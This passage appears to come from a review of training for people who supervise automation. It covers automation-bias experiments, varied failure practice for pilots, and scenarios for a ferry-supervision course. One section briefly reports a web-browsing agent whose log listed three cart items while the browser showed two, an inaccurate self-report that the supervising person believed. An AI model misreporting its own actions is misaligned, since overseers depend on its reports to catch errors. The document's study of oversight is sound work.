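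The exposed students also checked more often before faults occurred. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they requested about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the warned group. The experiment does not show that this extra checking helped them catch the first unreported fault, because students who caught it had not been checking significantly more than students who missed it. With so few students, however, a real link could easily go unnoticed.

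The result for the wrong diagnosis also needs caution, because that diagnosis came last. By then AFIRA had overlooked two faults in front of both groups, so their experience no longer differed much. The first nine faults allow a better comparison, because only the exposed students had seen AFIRA fail by that point. For those faults, both groups looked at about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. Having seen AFIRA overlook faults, the exposed students watched more closely for unreported faults but were no more inclined to check what it did report.

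Checking diagnoses would have helped. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. About a fifth of those who followed it sent the wrong repair order even though they had looked at every reading needed to prove the diagnosis wrong.

### One failure against twenty successes

Manzey and colleagues ran a larger, three-day experiment with 88 engineering students. The students learned to manage faults by hand and had to pass a test to take part. In this version, AFIRA carried out the whole repair once a student had confirmed its diagnosis. Everyone was again told that it was not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check.

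AFIRA gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave all the students either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, and finally a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the last, wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
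| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Experiencing a single failure cut the errors by more than three quarters, although the failure had happened up to two hours earlier. But the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more student in the half that experienced the failure, and one fewer in the other half, had followed the wrong diagnosis. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported this experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

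The researchers had expected students to become more careless the longer AFIRA worked properly, but students made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Failures seem to affect trainees much more than successes do. Students trusted AFIRA much less after the early failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for their trust to return to its starting level. Even then, they checked 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure.

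This is encouraging for trainers, but the 20 successes took about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such effects develop over months and years. Two of the students who had experienced the early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, though it can evidently reduce it.

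The 11 errors also show what exposure to failures needs to teach. Six students had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other five had, but when the simulation stopped and the researchers questioned them, four could not correctly say what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted AFIRA's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

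The researchers call this looking but not seeing. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when AFIRA was right, whereas students who accepted the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. A ferry supervisor could fail in the same way by opening the forward camera every two minutes, as she was taught, and closing it without comparing the image with the list of detected objects. An instructor who only counts how often she opens the camera will think the training has worked. Asking her what the camera showed and whether it matched the list would be a better check.

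### Protection is specific to what failed

All of these tests took place within hours of the exposure. Another group of researchers tested 45 people a week after training them for three and a half hours on a process-control simulation. Each person trained with automation that worked perfectly, gave wrong diagnoses or overlooked faults. In the three-hour test, everybody encountered both kinds of failure. Those whose automation had overlooked faults during training showed very high automation bias when the diagnosis was wrong.

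The eight correct diagnoses in the Berlin training may explain this. A trainee who sees AFIRA miss two faults and correctly diagnose eight others may learn that it sometimes misses faults but that its diagnoses are always right. Such a course teaches people not to assume all is well when no fault is reported, but it also gives them practice in trusting diagnoses. It could even make them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than they were before training, although the Berlin experiment found no such harm.

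Leaving wrong diagnoses out of a course is also more dangerous than leaving out overlooked faults. In the test a week later, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than overlooked faults did. Wickens and colleagues likewise found that when automation failed for the first time, wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice. Supervisors have to find the problem themselves in either case, but after a wrong diagnosis they must first reject the automation's explanation.

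Together, the experiments suggest that people become warier of the function they saw fail rather than of the whole system. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable in principle, because someone who can tell reliable functions from unreliable ones needn't distrust everything. They conclude that a course therefore has to include failures of each automated function, which is inconvenient for trainers.

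On the ferries, the software detects objects, classifies them, plans a path, reports the state of its sensors and alerts the supervisor when it needs help. A trainee who has only seen it overlook a kayak may watch the water more carefully and still approve a proposed turn towards another boat, so she also needs to see a bad path and a frozen camera. Training can cover a failure in each of the five functions, but each function can fail in many ways, and nobody has tested how finely people divide up a system when deciding what to trust. A supervisor who has seen the software mistake a kayak for a wake may or may not be warier when it labels a buoy as a boat.

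### Failures that nobody explains

Bahner and colleagues let AFIRA fail during training, and their experimenter told the students how many faults they had caught, so every student finished the training knowing that AFIRA had overlooked some. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, show what can happen when people have to work out for themselves what has failed.

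In one experiment, 181 psychology students ran a simulated juice factory. They mixed liquid from two tanks and had to produce as much juice as possible without overheating the mixture. Two displays, coloured liquid and temperature gauges, showed how hot each tank was. Each student practised with only one display, then worked with both on the screen. All had been told that the displays gave the same information and that they should switch if one gave them trouble.

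Halfway through each round, one display began to show the two input tanks as cool when they were not. Students who had practised with the other display carried on much as before, and 60% to 73% of them finished each round without overheating the mixture. When the colours failed for students who had practised with colours, only 6% succeeded in the first round, 16% in the second and 36% in the third. Students who had practised with gauges coped somewhat better when the gauges failed, improving from 23% to 50%.

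The students could see that the displays disagreed and that adding supposedly cool liquid made the mixture hotter. They also learned after each round that they had failed. Youmans and Ohlsson conclude that the students knew something was wrong but blamed their own decisions, so they changed how much liquid they added and kept using the faulty display.

The students in Berlin could already diagnose faults from the raw readings, and the experimenter told them what AFIRA had missed. Either may explain why exposure to one or two failures worked for them, when three failed rounds were not enough for most of the students in the juice factory. Until an experiment separates the two explanations, a trainer who stages a failure should also tell the trainee which part failed and which source of information was still correct.

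### Rival explanations

Lower trust in AFIRA after it failed cannot fully explain why the Berlin students checked it more. Their trust recovered during the session with 20 correct diagnoses while checking stayed high, and differences in trust between the three kinds of training disappeared during the test a week later. A general loss of trust should also have made students check AFIRA's diagnoses after it overlooked faults, but it did not. Students may well have lost trust in only one function. The Berlin questionnaire could not have detected this because it measured trust in AFIRA as a whole.

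Students may instead have learned a routine from the failures, such as looking at the oxygen level every few seconds. A routine can continue after the worry that prompted it has gone, which would explain why checking outlasted distrust. But one wrong diagnosis at the start of a session gives students little chance to practise a routine, and the warned students had also learned the same checks by hand. If a routine is involved, the failure probably gave students a reason to keep using one they already had.

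A less welcome possibility is that the students had learned that the experimenters plant faults. Any instruction sheet might include the line "Failures may occur," but a student who has seen two unreported faults in an hour can expect more in the test. This would also explain why protection was so specific and why the warned group caught up after a single surprise. Wickens and colleagues noted that earlier work had not separated the effects of automation errors from the effects of expecting them.

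It matters which of these explanations is right, because a checking routine could carry over to a real control room, while the expectation of a planted failure probably would not, since nobody plants failures there. None of the Berlin experiments can rule out that expectation, because all the participants were paid students in a laboratory who knew that somebody was watching their performance. A trainer could get closer to an answer by measuring how often supervisors check the automation in ordinary work, weeks after the course, when they expect no test.

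### Teaching too much distrust

If one failure can outweigh twenty successes, a course full of failures may produce supervisors who trust the automation too little. In slides for the National Academies, Wickens notes that people ignore automation or turn it off when they trust it less than its reliability warrants.

A course that teaches trainees to ignore a good aid deprives them of its benefits. Manzey and colleagues compared 56 students, some using AFIRA and others managing everything by hand, and those with AFIRA diagnosed faults faster and managed them better. But when AFIRA gave its first wrong diagnosis, up to half of the students using it followed that diagnosis, while 92.9% of those working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. The best policy for a student was therefore to use AFIRA and check its diagnoses.

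In the Berlin study, exposure to failures did not obviously make students too distrustful. Students who had seen an early wrong diagnosis checked more readings but took no longer, on average, to accept or reject a diagnosis. However, the researchers counted only the errors that students failed to catch. They did not count how often students rejected a correct diagnosis or raised the alarm over a healthy system, so the results could partly reflect a greater readiness to reject diagnoses, right or wrong. The extra checking may also be hard to sustain. Students managed nineteen readings a minute, about one every three seconds, for 100 minutes, but a supervisor may not be able to keep that up for a whole shift.

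The mix of cases in training probably matters too. AFIRA overlooked a fifth of the faults in the Berlin training and failed on three of fourteen in the test, so the students who became suspicious of it were about as suspicious as they should have been. A ferry system fails far less often, so the same suspicion there would lead mostly to needless stops. Preparing people for such rare failures is a separate problem, but trainers can limit excessive suspicion by mixing failures with cases where the automation is right and trainees are tempted to overrule it, and by recording needless interventions as well as missed failures.

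### Does it hold for AI agents?

AFIRA has only a few functions, and its participants knew what each was for. A coding agent, which writes and changes software on request, can go wrong in as many ways as a programmer can. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each person did two rounds of three short programming tasks in Python. In each round, the agent did one task correctly, made a visible mistake in another and made a hidden mistake in the third.

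The visible mistake caused the automatic checks to fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The hidden mistake passed those checks, which participants had been told covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task would not show this, but a participant who entered a charge and then an equal refund would see that the total was not zero.

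After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. In that round they had found and fixed 10 of 36 hidden mistakes (27.8%), and in the second they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). They tried to check the agent's work equally often in both rounds, in more than 90% of cases. They improved because more of them tested something that could have exposed the mistake, and more of them understood the result when a test did expose it.

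People supervising an AI agent may therefore also learn from seeing failures they had missed. But Dissanayake and colleagues did not set out to test training, and every group saw the results, so ordinary practice could account for some or all of the gain. Expecting to be tested probably contributed too, which is the same problem as in Berlin. One participant said of the second round that a failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

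Overall, encountering visible mistakes did not noticeably help people fix hidden ones. They fixed 38.9% of the hidden mistakes that came before a visible one and 40% of those that came after. This looks like the specificity found with AFIRA, since an error that sets off an alarm gives little practice in finding silent ones. But the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

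Timing may matter as well. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this finding suggestive, and the 11 cases come from only six people. A benefit that disappears after one success would be of little use in training. The finding also seems to contradict the 2012 experiment, in which students kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses, but both results could be right. A visible mistake may make people more alert for a few minutes, while a failure that shows them which check they should have made gives them a specific check to keep making.

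Exposure to failures also cannot replace the ability to judge the work. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the mistake but did not realise what the result meant, much like the students who looked at the nitrogen flow without taking it in. Participants were also no less confident when they were wrong. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a hidden mistake, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results hardly changed this. A trainer therefore cannot rely on trainees to say when they need more practice.

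### The inoculation argument

Some teachers hope that seeing a few failures will protect people against others. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) makes this case for people who use AI assistants. He borrows from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 to explain how people resist persuasion. Using vaccination as an analogy, McGuire argued that someone who has met a weak version of an argument and worked out how to answer it is harder to persuade with a strong version later.

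Komissarov applies this in three steps. People start out impressed by an AI system and accept what it produces. Then it makes an error that affects them personally, such as inventing a reference they have relied on. After that, they learn to judge which outputs to accept, which to verify and which to pass to an expert. He argues that instruction cannot replace the second step, because someone who has only heard that AI systems invent facts is easier to fool than someone who has already been fooled by one.

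The theory has considerable support in its original field. Komissarov cites a field experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues that showed short videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Those who watched became better at recognising manipulative content. He also cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation protects people even against arguments the treatment did not cover. This effect, which they call umbrella protection, is the one a trainer would most want.

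Komissarov's evidence about AI is much weaker. He relies on informal observations from his own teaching and short accounts of two of the 57 students on a course. One let an AI system design a whole application, which then produced wrong results during a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating", and afterwards designed the structure without AI and wrote tests for the parts. An AI system lavishly praised the other student's analysis, but a classmate immediately spotted a basic flaw in it. The student who had written the analysis then began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good. Komissarov acknowledges that he had no control group and may have selectively noticed cases that fitted his theory, and he presents the argument as a hypothesis to test.

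The Berlin experiments partly support him. Experiencing a failure prepared trainees for that kind of failure better than a warning did. The experiments also suggest that trainees need not be humiliated, since the students learned from a calm report of the faults they had overlooked. But students who had seen AFIRA miss faults were no better at catching its wrong diagnoses, even though detecting and diagnosing faults were closely related functions of the same aid. So far, exposure to automation failures seems to protect trainees against the kind of failure they experienced rather than give them umbrella protection.

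The student who learned to ask what was wrong may still point to a way round this. Asking that question could expose many kinds of failure, whereas watching the oxygen level exposes only one. If trainees can learn a general method of checking from a particular failure, experiencing a few might prepare them for a wider range of failures than it did in Berlin. Komissarov proposes a trial that could test this by randomly assigning people to experience failures, hear about them or receive no training, then measuring what they do with AI after a delay and whether any protection extends to other kinds of distortion. The delay matters because he reports that inoculation against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a reminder, and the longest delay in the experiments with simulated plants was a week.

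## Varying scenarios and withholding what will happen

The students in Berlin knew that AFIRA might fail, but not when. Many professional courses are more predictable. A pilot in a simulator often knows which emergency is coming, roughly when, and what the instructor wants to see. One speaker in NASA's *Training for Emergencies* described most of the airline training that observers had watched as "see the light and do the procedure". The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a training specialist who calls the usual practice for an approaching stall "choreography". (In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.)

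Trainees who are told which failure is coming practice responding to it but not recognizing it. Suppose an instructor tells a ferry trainee that the forward camera will freeze in two minutes. She can concentrate on ordering the ferry to hold position, and after a few repetitions she will do it quickly. But she has not had to notice that the picture has stopped, or work out that the camera is at fault and the sea is not just calm. On a real crossing, she would have to do both before she could respond.

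### The same emergency in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether pilots could apply rehearsed skills when emergencies differed from their training. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes the experiment. In a realistic Boeing 747 simulator, 18 working 747 pilots faced a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in their training. When the same emergencies occurred in circumstances that differed from the usual training, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

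These pilots had shown that they knew the responses, so ignorance of the procedure cannot explain the errors. But they no longer knew what was coming, and the emergency also looked different from the one in training. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) studied the first change by having airline pilots recover from a simulated stall both when they expected it and when it surprised them. The group later cited its result alongside Casner's as evidence that predictable training produces brittle skills, which work in tests that resemble the training but may fail in a real emergency.

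*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes airline pilots who were briefed on the correct way to recover from a stall and later faced one that they all agreed was a surprise. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. A recent briefing therefore does not ensure that pilots will follow the procedure when a stall surprises them, though pilots who depart from it can still recover.

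Geven's explanation is that people have to learn to recognise the many forms an emergency can take, and that ordinary drills skip this step. More of the same drills would not solve the problem. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) argues that modern aircraft can get into too many conditions for a checklist to cover. Bainbridge made much the same point about written procedures. A ferry whose software interprets whatever is on the water must also get into too many conditions to list.

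### Fourteen practice runs

Researchers in the Netherlands tried arranging the practice differently. They randomly assigned 20 airline pilots to two groups, then moved three of them to balance the groups' experience. The simulator behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of the pilots did not know well.

If one engine on such an aircraft fails, the other turns and rolls the aircraft. The pilot can correct this with the rudder and ailerons (movable surfaces on the tail and wings), but these rely on airflow, and below about 80 knots they can't counter a working engine at high power. Adding power at that speed makes the turn and roll worse. The pilot can keep control by reducing power or flying faster.

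Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, for a total of about half an hour in the air. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, four were low passes over a runway with a rudder failure, and four were low passes with an engine failure. Both groups flew the runs in pairs, but under different conditions.

| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run of a pair | Pilots heard what would fail and how to respond | Pilots heard only that something would fail |
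| Before the second run | Pilots heard that it was a repetition | Pilots heard what had failed and how to respond |
| Details of the failure | Mostly identical from run to run | Timing, side, wind, turbulence and visibility changed |
| Order | One kind of failure at a time | The three kinds alternated |

A pilot who does not know what will fail has to make sense of the symptoms. When the wind and timing vary between runs, the pilot can learn that they are incidental and that speed and power matter every time. Alternating the failures stops the pilot from assuming that the last solution will work again.

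The main test came shortly after the practice, at an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling each problem, but not landing with both. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed elsewhere and four lost control in the air.

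The groups used engine power differently. When the aircraft slowed to 80 knots near the end of the flight, pilots in the varied group had the good engine at 19% of full power on average, compared with 56% in the predictable group. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to losing roll control by adding power. The varied group used different power on the two engines to keep the aircraft straight for 46% of the last part of the flight, compared with 18% for the predictable group.

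### A principle or a general readiness for surprise

Varied practice might have made the pilots better at handling surprises of any kind, and a test given before the main one bears on that possibility. Every pilot took off in an aircraft whose airspeed indicator began to show a falling speed, although the aircraft was not slowing down. Pilots could detect the fault by comparing the indicator with other instruments, but their practice had not covered false readings.

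The groups did not differ significantly on this test. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to name the fault and those with predictable practice took 136 seconds, with nine usable times in each group. Both groups found the fault about equally surprising and hard to understand, and they did equally well on a test of manual flying. The advantage of varied practice appeared only when the test involved the relation between power, speed and control that the practice had taught, so varied practice had probably helped pilots grasp that relation better. If it had made them calmer or quicker in any emergency, it should have helped here too.

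The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest general benefit, and the 18-second difference was in the direction such a benefit would produce. The two tests also measured different things, because pilots had to land in the main test but only had to identify the false airspeed reading in the other.

The varied group also did not recognise the engine failure any sooner, taking 22 seconds on average to name it, compared with 20.5 for the predictable group. They seem to have named the rudder failure faster, in 11 seconds compared with 24, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it correctly, and the difference was not significant. In this experiment, variation clearly improved how pilots responded to a problem, but the evidence that it helped them recognise one is weaker. That matters for ferry supervisors because they are more likely to miss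 the kayak than to mishandle the order to stop.

Part of the gap in landings may simply reflect which engine failures each group had practised. The test involved a right-engine failure. The varied group had practised flying on after either engine failed, but the predictable group had flown on only after left-engine failures. It repeated a small number of runs, and the pilots had to abandon the take-off in every run in which the right engine failed. Covering more cases is part of what variation does, but here it made the test closer to the varied group's training than to the predictable group's. The researchers also changed the announcements, the details and the order together, so nobody can tell which of these produced the benefit.

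Attempts to teach general readiness have so far been less successful. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* tested a short routine for managing any surprise, including the stress it brings, with 25 airline pilots. The 13 who learned the routine did not fly detectably better than the other 12. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, another study from Delft University of Technology, concludes from the earlier Delft research that variation helps with surprises related to the training, but that researchers have yet to find a method for unrelated ones.

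The pilots in the main experiment were flying by hand, so its results apply to supervisors only by analogy. But supervisors can be surprised too. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) defines surprise as the response to a mismatch between what someone expects and what they perceive. It doesn't require a loud noise or sudden movement, and it can arise when something expected fails to happen, as when a ferry does not slow down for a kayak.

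### Exploring with and without hints

A second Delft experiment is closer to the supervisor's job because the pilots had to work out what was wrong with an autopilot. An autopilot has several modes, which control things like heading, altitude or speed, and each relies on particular sensors. When a sensor fails, the modes that use it become unreliable while the others keep working. For example, if the tube that measures airspeed is blocked during a climb, the airspeed reading rises falsely. A mode that uses airspeed will then control the aircraft incorrectly, but one that only holds the rate of climb will still work.

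In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), 45 private and commercial pilots without airliner qualifications spent two hours learning to use an autopilot and cope with its failures. All received the same introduction to how the system worked and then practised five failures twice each. The three groups of 15 differed in what they heard during the first attempt at each failure.

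One group was told beforehand what would fail and how to respond. A second group had to work this out alone, with only a general instruction to notice odd behaviour, identify the faulty part, work out what it affected and switch to something that still worked. The third group explored in the same way but received two hints. The first hint came 30 to 60 seconds after the failure and narrowed down the possible causes, for example by asking whether the pilot could determine the current heading. The second hint came near or after the end of the first attempt and narrowed down the solutions. Everyone had the full explanation before the second attempt.

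Later the same day, the pilots flew six test scenarios, four with new failures and two with failures they had practised. After each scenario, they said what they thought had failed.

| First attempt in training | Failures diagnosed correctly | Median score on a ten-question theory test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration with hints | 74.3% | 7 |
| Exploration alone | 51.4% | 6 |
| Explanation beforehand | 48.6% | 7 |

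The group with hints scored significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. (The percentages correspond to scores out of seven, but the paper describes six scenarios, so the scoring is not entirely clear.) The theory test, like the quiz on driver assistance, showed no difference between the groups.

By the second attempt, all three groups had received the same facts, so the hints must have helped through their timing. Pilots who hear the answer first can carry out the solution without connecting it to the symptoms. Pilots left alone may search in the wrong places and then hear an explanation of evidence they never looked at. A hint directs pilots to the evidence while it is still on the screen and leaves them to draw the conclusion. Van Leeuwen and colleagues similarly suggest that hints made pilots more likely to encounter the reasoning they were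 supposed to learn. They also considered whether exploring alone was too demanding, but the two exploring groups did not differ significantly in reported effort.

Exploration had some benefit even without hints. Among pilots who found the best mode still available, both exploring groups took just over two minutes on average, while the group with explanations took 152 seconds. Only the difference between exploring alone and hearing the explanation first was statistically significant. However, these averages exclude pilots who never found the best mode, and choosing a mode quickly does not replace the need to know what has failed.

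Pilots did about as well on the new failures as on the practised ones. This is more encouraging than the results with AFIRA, where seeing one kind of failure did not protect people against another. Differences in what the training taught may explain this. A pilot who has learned to ask which sensors feed which modes can ask the same about a sensor that has never failed before. The students in Berlin may only have learned which of AFIRA's functions to watch.

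The new failures were still similar to the old ones. In training, the motor that moves the elevator (which points the nose up or down) failed, and in the test, the corresponding motor for rolling the aircraft failed. The pilots also knew that the researchers were evaluating them, the aircraft indicated two of the six failures, and someone asked after every flight what had gone wrong. The experiment therefore tested diagnosis, and it provides little evidence of whether a supervisor would notice a fault with no alert, hours into a quiet shift.

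### Learning from errors and learning principles

Exploration usually means making mistakes, and some courses deliberately encourage them. In error-management training, people try things out on a task and the instructor treats their errors as something to learn from. These errors are the trainees' own, unlike the automation errors staged in Berlin. Van Leeuwen and colleagues summarise a 2008 meta-analysis by Keith and Frese, which pooled 24 studies and found that such training had a positive effect on average. Based on the meta-analysis, they expected a larger benefit for unfamiliar problems than for familiar ones, but they did not find one.

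A second meta-analysis, by Carolan and colleagues in 2014, found that exploration with more guidance worked better than exploration with less, but it did not report how guided exploration compared with training without exploration. The autopilot experiment adds that comparison, though it had only 15 pilots in each group and tested them all within hours of training. These findings suggest that a trainer who stops announcing failures also has to be ready to help.

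Trainers have long debated whether to teach procedures, which give the steps, or principles, which explain why the steps work. Crockett designed two courses on holding patterns (racetrack-shaped circuits that keep an aircraft in roughly the same place). One taught the sequence of actions, and the other taught the reasons for the manoeuvre and how its parts affect each other. For a ferry supervisor, a procedure might be to hold position whenever the forward camera freezes. The matching principle is that the supervisor cannot trust a function once its source of information has stopped, whatever the screen shows.

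Procedures work better than principles when time is short and the emergency is common. A supervisor with 20 seconds should not be working out from first principles which sensor feeds the collision software. But someone has to recognise the condition that calls for a procedure, and if no procedure fits, the supervisor has only principles to rely on.

Adding a lecture on principles to a course is not enough. All 45 pilots in the autopilot experiment had such an introduction, but those who then heard every answer in advance diagnosed only about half of the failures. The pilots seem to have needed practice applying the principles to problems whose answers they did not yet know.

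### Six scenarios from one script

Suppose the ferry school's course contains one scripted failure. It is midday and ferry 1 is halfway across the harbour. The instructor announces that the forward camera is about to freeze, the picture stops, and the trainee orders the ferry to hold position. Instead of repeating this five more times, the school could run the following scenarios.

| Scenario | Situation | What goes wrong | What gives it away | Best response |
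|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ferry 2, midday, leaving the quay | The forward camera freezes | The plotted position changes but the picture does not | Hold position |
| 2 | Ferry 1, dusk, halfway across | The software labels a kayak a wake | The camera shows an object that is missing from the software's list | Hold position |
| 3 | Ferry 3, fog | The radar picture freezes | Another ship reports that it is moving, but its radar echo stays put | Hold position |
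| 4 | Ferry 2, waiting at the quay | Nothing | The picture is still because the ferry is, and the clock in the corner is running | Leave the ferry alone |
| 5 | Ferry 1, night, strong current | The position signal freezes | Lights on shore slide past although the plotted position stands still | Steer by hand or drop anchor |
| 6 | Ferry 3, busy harbour | The forward camera freezes while the trainee is answering a request from ferry 1 | The plotted position changes but the picture does not | Hold position |

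In each of scenarios 1, 3, 5 and 6, one source has stopped updating, another contradicts it, and the supervisor has to stop the ferry by a means that does not depend on the failed source. The ferry, light, weather, traffic, moment of failure and which source fails all vary, so the trainee cannot rely on any of them as a sign of trouble.

Scenario 5 best tests whether she has understood. Holding position is the right order in the other three, but here the software does not have the ferry's position and so cannot hold it. A trainee who has learned "frozen display, hold position" will still give that order, much as some of the pilots added power when they should have reduced it.

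Scenarios 2 and 4 differ from the rest of the series. The kayak prevents her from answering every problem by looking for a frozen display, and the quiet wait at the quay lets the instructor see whether she raises false alarms.

Beforehand, the instructor says only that something may or may not go wrong. If the trainee has made no progress after a minute, the instructor can narrow the search without naming the fault by asking which of the trainee's screens should be changing. Afterwards, the instructor explains which part failed and which source of information was still right, a precaution suggested by the juice-factory experiment. The next attempt should use a different scenario from the set, so that the trainee has to apply the explanation rather than just repeat the same sequence of steps.

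Varied, unannounced scenarios belong after the basics. Most of the pilots in the autopilot experiment saw some value in exploratory training, as long as it did not come too early. Instructors should also expect trainees to look worse during the course. In the 14 practice runs, the varied group generally took longer to name the failures than the predictable group, which is unsurprising because the predictable group already knew the answers. A school that compared the two courses by speed in practice would have chosen the predictable one, after which eight out of ten pilots missed the runway.

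Nobody has established how much variety is best, and six is only a convenient number. Neither Delft experiment has shown that the advantage lasts until the next day, let alone until a supervisor meets her first real failure. The scenarios also vary only in ways the school has thought of. If every scenario involves a frozen source, the set does not prepare her for a source that keeps updating but is wrong, such as a position reading that slowly drifts from the true position.

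The school also has to decide when each scenario should begin. *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022) compared two starting points in a study of 40 airline pilots, who practised recovering from stalls for half an hour. One group started each exercise from a pause, at the moment they had to respond. The other flew the aircraft into the stall, ignoring the alarms, and then recovered. Afterwards, both groups watched six situations and judged whether each was a real or false stall.

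Pilots who had flown into the stalls themselves tended to judge better, presumably because they had watched the signs develop. The difference was only a trend, although the report's summary presents it as confirmed. The same pilots felt more time pressure when a later stall surprised them. Landman and colleagues suspect they had become used to choosing when the stall happened, and recommend combining self-induced stalls with surprise ones.

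In a ferry exercise, the instructor can let three ordinary crossings run for a few minutes and then introduce a fault into one of them without warning. The trainee has already seen normal operation in the same session and can watch the anomaly develop, but she does not decide when it starts.

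## Practising the intervention

A ferry trainee who notices that the forward camera has frozen must then choose an action, carry it out while there is room to stop, and check that it worked. A few practice runs can improve this part of the job, at least in driving simulators, where researchers have studied takeovers closely. But practice can also teach people to make the wrong response quickly, and it helps little when the stop button does not work.

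### Five possible responses

A supervisor who suspects trouble can stop the system, override one of its decisions while it keeps running, take manual control, hand the problem to someone else, or let the system continue. Each response needs different preparation.

| Response | On the ferry | What the trainee has to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Order the ferry to hold position | Giving the order quickly, and recognising where stopping is dangerous, such as in the path of a ship |
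| Override | Reject a proposed turn to port but leave the software in charge | Correcting one decision without switching off functions that still work |
| Take manual control | Steer by hand | Steering, after a check of speed, heading and nearby traffic |
| Hand over to another person | Ask a colleague to take ferry 2 | Saying what is wrong and what she has tried, then waiting for the colleague to accept |
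| Let the system continue | Leave the ferry on its course | Finding evidence that the software has the problem in hand, and setting a point at which to step in |

Stopping the system needs the least preparation, because one order deals with many kinds of trouble. Manual control needs the most, since the supervisor has to keep up a skill she rarely uses. Letting the system continue is the right decision when the software has already planned a path around a kayak, but a course can easily leave this option out because it looks like doing nothing.

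After any of these, she has to confirm that the ferry, or her colleague, has responded. If she has ordered the ferry to hold position, its speed should fall. If she has handed it to a colleague, the colleague should acknowledge the handover aloud, or each may think the other is in charge.

A ferry trainee should look for a falling speed or a steady view of the shore, and not just for a message that the ferry is holding position, because the system's own report is easy to accept but can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a software agent that operates a web browser. One of them added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

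### Takeover training for drivers

The driving studies mostly concern conditionally automated cars, in which the driver may do something else until the car requests a takeover. The time budget is how long the car would take to reach the hazard if it carried on. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers and cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than average, so a time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for them.

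Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, tested what practice adds to instruction. They randomly assigned 48 new drivers in China, with an average age of 22, to three groups of 16. The baseline group learned only how to use the automation. The instruction group also studied accidents, the system's limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility.

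The practice group had all of this and then learned to take over step by step. Drivers stopped their other task and scanned the road and mirrors. They switched off the automation with the brake, the steering wheel or a button, and chose a manoeuvre. They repeated the takeover four times and heard after each attempt how fast and accurate they had been.

All the drivers then did arithmetic or a memory task on a screen during a simulated drive with four takeovers. A voice announced roadworks or fog ahead and told them to take over in 6 or 10 seconds.

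| Compared with the baseline group | Instruction only | Instruction and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.85 seconds shorter | 0.82 seconds shorter |
| Average distance from the lane's centre | No significant difference | 0.11 metres smaller |
| Workload, as rated by drivers from 0 to 20 | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower |

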